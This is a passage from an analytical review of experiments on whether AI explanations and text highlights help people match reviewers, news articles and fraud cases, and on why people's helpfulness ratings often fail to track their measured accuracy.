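|---|---|---|
| All matches made by staff | 197 | 3.94 |
| All matches made by the software | 194 | 3.90 |
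| Matches made by both | 82 | 4.10 |
| Made by staff only (calculated) | 115 | 3.83 |
| Made by the software only (calculated) | 112 | 3.75 |

The difference between staff and software was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). Xi and colleagues conclude that the software matched the quality of human experts, but this result does not prove that the two methods are equally good, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

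The 82 shared matches count towards both averages and so make them more alike. Without these matches, staff were ahead by about 0.07 points. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.93, which makes the difference uncertain by roughly

1.96 × 0.93 × √(1/115 + 1/112) ≈ 0.24 points

either way. The data are therefore compatible with an advantage of about 0.3 points for staff or 0.2 points for the software. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since this calculation treats the ratings as independent although most judges gave several.

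To show that the methods were equally good for practical purposes, the organisers would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference they could tolerate. These results would be reassuring if they could accept a difference of half a point, but they would need a larger study if even 0.2 points mattered.

Matches that both staff and software had chosen received the highest ratings. A competition could therefore accept those matches and spend its staff's time on the ones where staff and software disagree, which is also where an explanation would have the most opportunity to help.

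Manual assignment took about a week in earlier years. In 2025, collecting information about the judges and running the software took only five to seven hours for the whole competition. In the two tracks outside the experiment, staff spent another four to five hours adjusting the results, for a total of nine to twelve. Nobody measured whether these adjustments improved the matches. Xi and colleagues suggest comparing adjusted assignments with fully manual and fully automatic ones in future. This would show what staff add to the software's choices, and including a group with explanations could show whether explanations help staff add more.

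Xi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Carpenter, Corvillón and Shah of reviewer assignment at ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile where astronomers compete for observing time by submitting proposals. After the switch to automated assignment, average similarity scores and reviewers' ratings of their own expertise both rose, and assigning reviewers took much less manual effort. Because the software chooses assignments with high similarity, the rise in reported expertise is better evidence of an improvement than the rise in similarity. But the study compared different rounds of proposals, so changes in the proposals or reviewers could also have contributed. Like the Harvard experiment, it did not test whether explaining a score helps a person who makes the final decision.

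### A trial with real assigners

Kim and colleagues suggest that a trial of explanations could use the gold-standard dataset, but they warn that ratings from different people are hard to compare. If an editor rates a match 3 but the reviewer rated their own expertise 4, the editor may have misjudged the match or may just rate more strictly than the reviewer.

Asking editors to choose between papers instead of rating them would avoid this problem. An editor could see one reviewer's publications and two papers that the reviewer had rated, then choose the paper the reviewer is better qualified to review. The choice would be correct if the reviewer had given that paper the higher rating. A strict reviewer might rate the two papers 3 and 2 where a generous one would rate them 5 and 4, but the order is the same.

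Participants would be people who have assigned reviewers before. Each could judge 20 reviewer-paper pairs, half with a plain display of affinity scores and publications, and half with a display that also shows the reviewer's closest papers and matching sentences. Experts are scarce, and fewer are needed if everyone uses both displays, as in the movie experiment. Half of the participants who judge a pair should see it with one display, and the rest should see it with the other.

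The trial should include equal numbers of pairs that the affinity scores put in the right and the wrong order, and report accuracy separately for each. Suppose the added information raises accuracy by 4 points when the scores are right and lowers it by 10 points when they are wrong. At the error rates of SPECTER+MFR, the average effects would be:

- on easy pairs, 0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 10 = +2.3 points
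- on hard pairs, 0.60 × 4 − 0.40 × 10 = −1.6 points

The same display would help with the easy choices and do harm on the hard ones.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of decisions needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 60% to 70%, each display needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353 decisions

With two displays and separate results for right and wrong scores, that makes about 1,410 decisions, or 71 people judging 20 pairs each. This treats each person's 20 decisions as independent, so a real trial would need more participants. At two minutes per pair, each person would spend 40 minutes, which is reasonable to ask of an experienced editor.

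Stelmakh and colleagues told participants that they would release the ratings with names attached, so an editor might recognise a reviewer and rely on personal knowledge. The displays should hide names and exclude reviewers whom the editor knows well. They should also leave out anything the reviewer published after giving the ratings, because a later paper could build on one of the two being compared. That would make the answer obvious and overstate the reviewer's expertise at the time.

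The main drawback is that editors normally choose between reviewers, not between papers. A second part of the trial could use the LR-Bench pairs, which compare two reviewers for one paper. The correct answers for those pairs depend on both reviewers using the self-rating scale the same way, so it would be safer to keep only pairs whose ratings differ by at least two points. That would leave mostly easy choices, so to test hard ones the researchers would need a better standard than self-ratings, such as a panel of specialists who read both reviewers' work and compare them directly.

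## Perceived helpfulness and measured performance

The colleagues who tried R2P2 liked it, but people also liked the highlights that made them worse at matching news articles. At the end of the news-matching experiment, Kim et al. asked everyone who had seen highlights whether the highlights were helpful. Most people in each of the four groups said yes, including the SHAP and BERTSum groups, whose accuracy on the hard questions was about ten points below that of people with no highlights.

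SHAP's users may have had a fair reason to say yes, because the question didn't mention accuracy and SHAP's highlights, unlike BERTSum's, did save time.

Kim and colleagues also asked two more specific questions.

| | SHAP | BERTSum | Co-occurrence | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard questions, compared with control | Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Time on hard questions, compared with control | Shorter | Longer | Shorter | Shorter |
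| Were the highlights helpful? | Mostly yes | Mostly yes | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
| What information was the most helpful? | No clear favourite | Mostly the highlights | Mostly the highlights | Mostly the highlights |
| Were there too many highlights? | Strongest agreement | Less agreement | Less agreement | Less agreement |

A designer who asked either specific question would have had reason to suspect SHAP, but would not have found the problem with BERTSum. BERTSum's few highlights were unlikely to seem cluttered, and most of its users named them as the most helpful part of the page. Readers have no reason to complain about a missing detail they never see, such as the rivers in the Calbuco question. The broad question therefore failed to separate helpful highlights from harmful ones, but people's opinions still contained some useful information.

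### Why people could misjudge the highlights

Participants lacked the information they needed to judge whether the highlights helped them. Each person used one display throughout, so nobody could compare their own performance with and without highlights. They learned the right answers only for the two practice questions. Kim and colleagues paid the bonuses after collecting all the data, so participants couldn't use the payments to gauge their accuracy during the task either.

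Feedback might not have helped much anyway. Suppose someone answers 12 hard questions without highlights and 12 with SHAP, at the average accuracy of each group. They can expect 5.6 right answers without highlights and 4.2 with SHAP. But chance alone typically moves a score out of 12 by about

√(12 × 0.466 × 0.534) ≈ 1.7 questions

which is more than the difference between the two. By this calculation, over a third of such people would get at least as many right with SHAP as without it. A loss that is clear in the average of a whole group is almost invisible to each member.

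Participants had no baseline and little feedback, but the experiment's design doesn't establish that this is why they answered positively. Other explanations are conjecture. People may mistake ease of reading for accuracy, which fits SHAP's fast users better than BERTSum's slow ones. They may have credited the highlights for their success on the four easy questions, which they would probably have got right anyway. Some may have been polite. Providing a baseline doesn't fully solve the problem either, since people in the movie-genre experiment used every interface and their ratings still improved more clearly than their accuracy.

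Some evidence from another task suggests that people favour help that looks easy to use. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) showed 126 people pairs of step-by-step plans for answering maths and trivia questions. People chose the plan they expected to help more, and then received one of the two at random. Their choices predicted which plan led to faster and more accurate answers less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People preferred shorter plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but these features did not predict which plans helped. People made these choices before using a plan, whereas Kim and colleagues asked for opinions afterwards.

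### Preferring the explanation that catches fewer errors

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave each participant two kinds of explanation. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each photograph and was right for 18 of them.

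For half the photographs, the explanation was a list of the main ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised. For the other half, it was four photographs of meals the AI had supposedly identified as similar. Sixty-five people saw both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

| | Ingredient lists | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
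| Helpfulness (out of 5) | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Chosen as the more helpful of the two | 68% | 32% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted the ingredient lists more and mostly called them more helpful, but they caught more of the AI's errors when they saw photographs of similar meals. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a person could see that the "similar" meals in the photographs were different food.

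Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people accepted the recommendation without checking. They also suggest that the lists made the AI seem more competent. They did not test either idea directly.

The preference for lists was not clearly a mistake, because overall accuracy was about the same with both kinds of explanation. If lists raise accuracy by 3 points when the AI is right and lower it by 15 when the AI is wrong, the break-even formula shows that they are the better choice for an AI that is right more than 83% of the time (15 / 18). The 3-point gain was not statistically significant, so the true threshold could be higher. For someone who mainly wants to catch errors, the similar meals are the better choice however accurate the AI is.

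Helpfulness ratings matched accuracy better in a simpler comparison. People who saw either kind of explanation rated the AI's helpfulness higher than those who saw only its recommendations (3.78 against 3.26), and they were also more accurate (74% against 68%). The accuracy gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test appears to treat all 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from only 84 people.

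People's preferences also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation and the true fat content, and predicted what the AI would decide. This time 62% preferred the similar meals, and accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the two online experiments and got the same main results.

They then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the original decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, unlike most of the people who had made the same decisions silently. Buçinca and colleagues think talking made the participants consider the explanations more carefully. Eleven people are too few to be sure, but the result is a reason to be cautious about opinions from interviews and demonstrations, such as the feedback on R2P2. An editor working alone against a deadline may use the tool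 differently and form a different opinion of it.

### Confidence without accuracy

Most experiments show people an AI's answer and its explanation together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed people's confidence. An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* showed them one at a time. Twenty-seven master's students solved up to 16 puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a short text from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most affected the AI's answer.

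| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose significantly when people saw the AI's answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose significantly only when they saw the explanation. There was no sign that explanations helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the 206 trials the researchers analysed for this, when the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation, and when it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%.

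The experiment was so small that it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Participants always saw the explanation last, and no group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation. Some of the increase in confidence, which was only a fifth of a point, may therefore have come from spending longer on the puzzle.

Confidence can also be misplaced when people read more into an explanation than it contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each kind, they judged two statements, only one of which the explanation could settle.

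One explanation was a bar chart of how important each medical measurement was to the model overall. One statement to be judged from the chart was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes. The right answer was "cannot infer", because a long bar means that a measurement matters to the model, not that a higher value raises the predicted risk.

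For statements of this type, people answered correctly at most 39% of the time with any kind of explanation. Those who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who recognised that the answer couldn't be inferred from the explanation. This difference in confidence was significant for the bar chart and for a display of the whole model, but not for the other two kinds of explanation. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the answers, since people who are unsure may also choose "cannot infer".

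People found the bar chart easier to understand than a sentence describing what would have changed the prediction, and they understood its content better. But they also more often inferred things from it that it didn't show. So people can rate an explanation as easy to understand, and understand what it shows well, while having little awareness of what it leaves out.

SHAP's users could have made a similar mistake with the news articles. If they took a dark cyan word as proof that the article matched the summary on that point, and not just as a reason for the article's score, they would have felt helped while being misled. Kim and colleagues did not test how participants interpreted the colours, so this is a guess.

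People cannot easily tell whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people reported understanding this process best when they saw explanations generated independently of it. They found reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, helpful in only 56.5% of cases.

The same study also found that people trusted an answer less when they called its reasoning trace unhelpful, and that most of those answers were wrong. Ratings of individual explanations can therefore help identify wrong answers, information that is lost in an overall rating of the tool.

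### What ratings can measure

Ratings are direct evidence of people's experience and attitudes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with a system's advice. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Someone can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it and follow its mistakes. A questionnaire can measure trust, but researchers have to look at people's decisions to measure appropriate reliance.

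Ratings are also a good way to find out whether a display is tiring, confusing or cluttered. The complaints about SHAP revealed a fault that Kim and colleagues could not have found from accuracy alone.

People's willingness to use a display also affects how much it helps them. Suppose one display raises accuracy by 12 points but people use it for only 30% of their decisions, while another raises accuracy by 5 points and people use it for 90%. If each display's gain doesn't depend on which decisions people use it for, the first adds 3.6 points overall and the second adds 4.5. Ratings could help predict use, but people don't always do what they say they will, so a designer should also record how often people open the display.

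Helpfulness ratings can overstate or understate how much explanations improve performance. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people checked whether software had aligned images correctly. They rated the AI as more helpful when it gave explanations, but their accuracy was slightly lower, at 68% compared with 71%. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who saw explanations they could act on scored significantly higher, but their survey answers were no better than those of people who saw empty explanations or none.

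Choosing displays by their ratings could also discourage designers from disclosing the displays' limits. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) compares a notice of what an explanation covers with a chatbot that clarifies this and gives further information. For one kind of explanation, people found the level of detail less sufficient with the notice alone. The paper suggests that stating an explanation's limits may make people notice what is missing. In document matching, a note that the highlights may miss important passages could similarly lower ratings, even if it led people to read more carefully.

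### Testing whether ratings track benefit

The simplest way to test whether perceived helpfulness matches measured performance is to check whether the display with the highest average rating also improves performance the most. In a version of this test, the search-result bars from the aerospace experiment had higher ratings and slightly faster sessions. But an experiment with four displays gives only four points of comparison, and agreement between averages doesn't show whether the people who gave high ratings were the ones who benefited.

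Comparing people within one group has a different problem, because it confuses benefit with skill. Here are three invented readers:

| | Accuracy without highlights | Accuracy with highlights | Benefit | Helpfulness rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 80% | 70% | −10 points | 6 |
| Reader B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 5 |
| Reader C | 20% | 30% | +10 points | 4 |

The highlights lowered the accuracy of the reader who liked them most, but a researcher who saw only the last column and the accuracy with highlights would find that higher ratings went with higher accuracy. The data from Kim and colleagues cannot show whether people who rated a display higher benefited more from it, because each person used only one display and nobody's individual benefit is known.

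In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted parts of line graphs. Each person saw highlights with one of four levels of correctness, from 55% to 100%. People's ratings were related to their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. Outside an experiment, users seldom know how correct an explanation is, so they can't tell when their own impression is informative.

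To measure individual benefit, each person has to work both with and without the highlights, on different questions and in random order. The researcher can then subtract one accuracy from the other and compare the result with the person's rating. This takes many questions. With 12 in each condition and accuracy near 50%, chance gives each person's measured benefit a standard deviation of about

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 12) ≈ 0.20, or 20 points

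Suppose the true benefits vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their correlation with the ratings is 0.5. The noise in the measured benefits would shrink the correlation that the researcher sees to about

0.5 × √(10² / (10² + 20²)) ≈ 0.22

An experiment would need about 160 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. With 100 questions per condition, the observed correlation would be about 0.41, and 45 people would be enough. A small study may therefore find no link between ratings and benefit simply because it included too few questions.

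In a related comparison, Balepur and colleagues found that participants did about equally well with the plans they had personally preferred and the ones they had rejected. This counts against the idea that each person knows what suits them even if the majority is wrong.

Researchers could also ask for a rating after every question and check whether people can tell good highlights from bad ones. They would compare the accuracy of people with and without highlights on each question, then see whether ratings were higher where highlights improved accuracy more. If BERTSum's users rated the Calbuco highlights as highly as those that included the deciding detail, the ratings would be of little use for finding omissions.

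Researchers could also reword the questionnaire to ask people how many of the 12 hard questions they thought they had got right, and how many they would have got right without the highlights, instead of whether the highlights were helpful. They could then compare each person's first estimate with their real score, and the average of the second estimates with the control group's average score. If SHAP's users had guessed seven with the highlights and five without them, they would have overestimated their own score by about three and wrongly believed that the highlights had raised it.

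## What crowdsourced matching experiments measure

Accuracy is a better test of a display than people's opinions of it, but it depends on the questions, the people and the conditions of the experiment. Kim and colleagues found that people with Semantic highlights answered 58.6% of the hard questions correctly. These paid online participants were finding the source of an edited news summary, usually in under a minute, which is a different task from choosing a reviewer as an editor does.

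### One right answer or several

Kim and colleagues added one detail to the summary that determines the answer to each hard question, so accuracy measures how well people find a specific fact in several long texts. Highlights that link each summary sentence to the most similar sentences in those texts suit that task very well.

Editors sometimes need to find a specific fact too, such as whether a reviewer has used a certain dataset. But they also have to weigh one kind of expertise against another, which they can't do from a single sentence in a publication list. Kim and colleagues give the example of a paper on a new optimisation method for deep learning. Many deep learning researchers could review it, someone who also knows optimisation theory would be better, and someone who has worked on similar methods might be better still.

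Counting several answers as acceptable would also shrink the measured effects. Suppose that one of the two wrong articles in each hard question had been good enough, and that people who missed the best article chose between the other two at random. If a share *a* of people choose the best article, the share making an acceptable choice is

a + (1 − a) / 2

| | Best article only | Two acceptable articles |
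|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 35.2% | 67.6% |
| Control | 46.6% | 73.3% |
| Semantic | 58.6% | 79.3% |

Semantic's advantage over the control group falls from 12 points to 6, because half of the mistakes no longer count as mistakes.

An editor may also face a shortlist on which nobody is suitable. The news-article experiment had no such questions, so it did not test whether highlights help people reject every candidate. Highlights might make this harder, since the purpose-built methods highlight something in every article.

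Reviewers' records are also much longer than news articles. Fifty 200-word abstracts total 10,000 words, about five times the combined length of three typical articles, and the editor has a list of reviewers to consider.

### The case for a cheap first test

The news task spared Kim and colleagues the cost of recruiting editors, the work of modifying conference software, and the wait for feedback on each assignment. Base payments to its 275 participants came to about $870. They call the task a "first-pass test" for promising methods and suggest adding questions with several right answers or none. They also want further experiments before anyone uses such highlights in areas like hiring.

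This is a good argument for using the task to catch harmful displays early. If highlighting makes people worse at finding a fact in three news articles, its designers should have to show that it works on fifty papers before editors rely on it. The argument for using the task to choose the best display is weaker. An editor who wants to know a reviewer's general field might find BERTSum's summaries useful, but the edited questions gave participants little reason to care about an article's general subject. A method that does well may also need changes. The colleagues who tried R2P2 found the titles of a reviewer's closest papers more useful than the matching sentences, although the sentences were more like what had worked on the news articles.

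### How the mix of questions changes the result

Twelve of the 16 questions were hard because Kim and colleagues wanted to study hard questions. With a different mix, the same highlights would have produced very different overall figures. Suppose everyone answers all the easy questions correctly. If a share *h* of the questions is hard, then

overall accuracy = h × accuracy on hard questions + (1 − h) × 100%

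| | Hard questions only | 75% hard | 20% hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the highest affinity score | 33.3% | 50% | 87% |
| SHAP | 35.2% | 51% | 87% |
| Control | 46.6% | 60% | 89% |
| Semantic | 58.6% | 69% | 92% |

The assumption slightly flatters every group, because all of them made a few mistakes on the easy questions.

When 75% of the questions are hard, the accuracy gap between the SHAP and Semantic groups is about 18 points. When 20% are hard, the gap is about 5 points, which a small experiment would probably miss. But the Semantic group makes 22% fewer mistakes than the control group in both cases. In 1,000 decisions, 200 of them hard, the control group would make about 107 mistakes and the Semantic group about 83. Whether 24 fewer mistakes justify a new tool depends on how serious the mistakes are.

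The few errors on easy questions matter when comparing people with the affinity scores. If people got 97% of the easy questions right (an invented figure), they would do 3 points worse on those questions than if they had followed the scores. On the hard questions, they do 13.3 points better than the scores without highlights. The two effects cancel out when about 18% of the questions are hard, since 3 / (3 + 13.3) = 0.18. With fewer hard questions than that, people would do better to pick the top-scoring article every time.

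### Professional fraud analysts

Two studies of fraud detection show how the mix of cases and the measure of success can change a conclusion. Both used the same three professional analysts, who review online purchases that a model rates as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. The explanations listed the six features that most influenced the model's fraud score, according to SHAP or a similar method (LIME or TreeInterpreter).

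*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested analysts on a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts were most accurate, at 62%, when they saw only the purchase details. Adding the model's score cut their time per purchase from 60 seconds to 45 but lowered their accuracy to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

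Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, made the experiment more like the analysts' real work. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, which was the actual rate. Analysts could pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague instead of having to accept or reject it. Some purchases came with fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address. The main measure of success was the share of possible revenue that the shop would lose through mistakes:

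loss = (0.8 × value of good purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all good purchases)

Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the shop three times its value. Blocking a good purchase costs less because the customer may pay with another card. Good purchases count fourfold because satisfied customers come back.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of equal value, 15 of them fraudulent. If the analyst blocks 10 good purchases and approves 8 frauds, accuracy is 82% and the loss is (8 + 24) / 340 = 9.4%. If the analyst instead blocks 3 good purchases and approves 11 frauds, accuracy rises to 86%, but the loss also rises, to 10.4%.

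The table shows the results of both studies. The second column gives the accuracy figures from the 2021 study, recalculated for a fraud rate of 15%.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 study | The same, at 15% fraud (calculated) | Accuracy, 2022 study | Revenue lost, 2022 study | Seconds, 2022 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 77% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
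| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 80% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Details, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the 2022 study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate but did not significantly reduce the loss. Adding explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. Analysts were still sure of their decisions more often with real explanations (27% to 36% of the time) than with the score alone (24%). Accuracy and loss were both highest with LIME. Approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate, which is higher than any accuracy in the table.

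The recalculated column uses the rates at which analysts in the 2021 study caught frauds and blocked good purchases. With purchase details alone, they caught 35.9% of the frauds and blocked 15.7% of the good purchases. If they behaved the same way when 15% of purchases were fraudulent, their accuracy would be

0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × (100% − 15.7%) = 77.0%

The 2022 study found almost exactly that. Purchase details alone gave the highest accuracy in the original sample, but with a realistic share of fraud, all three kinds of explanation give slightly higher accuracy.

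The fraud rate does not explain why the score lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in the other. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unnaturally high rate in the earlier sample may have distorted the analysts' judgement. But the later study changed several things at once, and by then the analysts had more practice with the scores, so the cause is uncertain. Amarasinghe and colleagues also write that the earlier study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but in that study Jesus and colleagues report no significant gain over the score alone, which agrees with the later study's result.

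Three analysts is a very small sample, although the organisation had no others. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, got no feedback, and knew the purchases had already been made. In interviews, they said they wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data, which fits Fok and Weld's theory.

The news-article experiment counts every wrong choice equally, whereas the loss researchers use to test affinity scores against reviewers' own ratings gives more weight to worse mistakes.

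### Paid participants in a hurry

The bonuses in the news-article experiment encouraged people to skim and rely on the highlights. An editor with more time could find a detail that the highlights missed, and might find it without any help, so SHAP would probably do less harm and Semantic would probably help less.

Paid study participants may also give explanations little attention. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited through Prolific to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made an initial prediction, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final one. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five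 seconds on the AI's advice.

However, these participants weren't simply careless. The hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI's answer matched everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Final choices that took under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on harder cases. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong.

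Nearly everyone in the news-article experiment passed its two attention checks, which shows that they followed the instructions but not that they studied the highlights. Logging which passages were on screen, and for how long, would give some indication of whether people read the deciding sentence.

The participants were not experts. Matching news articles doesn't require expertise, but assigning reviewers does, and an editor may know things about a reviewer that the highlights don't show. That knowledge could protect an editor from misleading highlights, though evidence from other fields gives little reason to expect this. Wrong advice lowered the accuracy of human-resources staff about as much as that of students, and the experienced fraud analysts got no measurable benefit from explanations.

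### Earlier experiments with highlighted text

In several earlier experiments, highlights saved time without raising accuracy. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) asked 1,337 crowdworkers a yes-or-no question about each text in a series. The questions were whether a research abstract described a study of older adults, whether it described a study of technology for socialising online, and whether an Amazon review was about a book. Two researchers had judged which highlights were useful, so the team could vary the share of texts with useful highlights from none to all.

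| | Older adults | Social technology | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy without highlights | 67% | 67% | 94% |
| Median accuracy when all highlights were useful | 78% | 67% | 94% |
| Median time without highlights | 12.8 seconds | 32.5 seconds | 15.6 seconds |

Even perfect highlighting did not significantly raise accuracy on any of the three questions, including the one about older adults, where the difference was 11 points. Useful highlights made people significantly faster on the other two questions. In a later test with more abstracts on each page, they cut the median time by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. Poor highlights lowered accuracy in some comparisons. Ramírez and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which highlighting the relevant paragraphs of privacy policies saved time but left accuracy unchanged.

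Ramírez and colleagues also tested software-generated highlights, including some from an early version of BERTSum. BERTSum's top sentence was useful for only 38% to 56% of the texts, depending on the question. A program that looked for an answer to the specific question did only slightly better overall, at 40% to 59%. It highlighted something even when the text had no relevant passage. None of the software significantly raised accuracy.

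These results are consistent with the gain from Semantic highlights on the news articles. Someone judging a single abstract can read most of it, so highlights mainly reduce how much they have to read. In the news experiment, highlights influenced whether people saw the deciding sentence. This suggests accuracy gains are more likely when people have far more text than they can read, as editors do. However, no experiment here varied the amount of text while keeping the highlights the same.

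### How the effect changes with practice

The news-article experiment took a single sitting, but an editor might use the same display for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that help describe what could happen over that time. The example uses invented accuracies for four groups of editors on their 200th decision.

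| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never had highlights | 47% |
| Gets highlights for the first time | 36% |
| Has had highlights all along | 50% |
| Had highlights until now, but has just lost them | 44% |

- The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets the highlights: 36 − 47 = −11 points.
- The habituation effect is the difference that past use makes: 50 − 36 = +14 points.
- The global effect compares constant use with no use: 50 − 47 = +3 points. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
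- The skilling effect shows whether using the highlights has changed how well people work without them: 44 − 47 = −3 points.

In this example, a display that helps regular users would fail a one-day trial. A display could also pass the trial but hurt regular users if they gradually stopped checking what the highlights left out.

Each participant in the news-article experiment used one display throughout, so the results are global effects averaged over the first 16 questions. The questions came in random order, so Kim and colleagues could have checked whether SHAP did less harm towards the end, but they report only averages. Separating the immediate effect from habituation would require some participants to start using the highlights partway through, and measuring the skilling effect would require removing the highlights for others. Wang and Baiocchi propose an experiment with both groups.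 Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

Wang and Baiocchi tested their design with simulations, so their paper does not show which way habituation goes in practice. In the experiment by Ramírez and colleagues, crowdworkers who saw highlights made fewer mistakes as they gained experience, while experience made no significant difference to the accuracy of those who saw none. Workers could quit at any time, though, so the later answers may come from more committed people. The fraud analysts took 67 seconds per purchase with SHAP, the first explanation they saw, and 56 seconds with random features near the end. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations.

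Practice also complicates experiments in which each person uses several displays, such as the one on movie genres. Editors who learn from highlights to read the end of an abstract may keep doing so when the highlights are gone. Their accuracy without highlights would then be higher than if they had never seen any, so the highlights would appear less useful than they are. Wang and Baiocchi show that if past exposure changes people's behaviour, switching assistance on and off at random for each decision gives a biased estimate of the effect of constant use. A trial with editors could reduce this problem by also comparing the displays on each editor's first block of questions, before anyone has switched.

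### Explanations in the wider record

SHAP's failure on the news articles fits a broader pattern. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI was more accurate than both the people and the best team. Fok and Weld would also expect greater trust to help in that case.

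*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is about 20 points, as Kim and colleagues assumed, g is about 0.6 for the 12-point gain from Semantic highlights and about −0.6 for the 11.4-point loss from SHAP.

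On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For decisions between fixed options, which include most matching tasks, the gap from the better of the two was −0.27. Experiments with explanations did not differ significantly from those without, and neither the AI's stated confidence nor the type of participant made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to these factors and more to how people and AI divide the work.

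Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The hard news questions resemble the first case, since the control group was right more often than the affinity scores, and the easy questions resemble the second.

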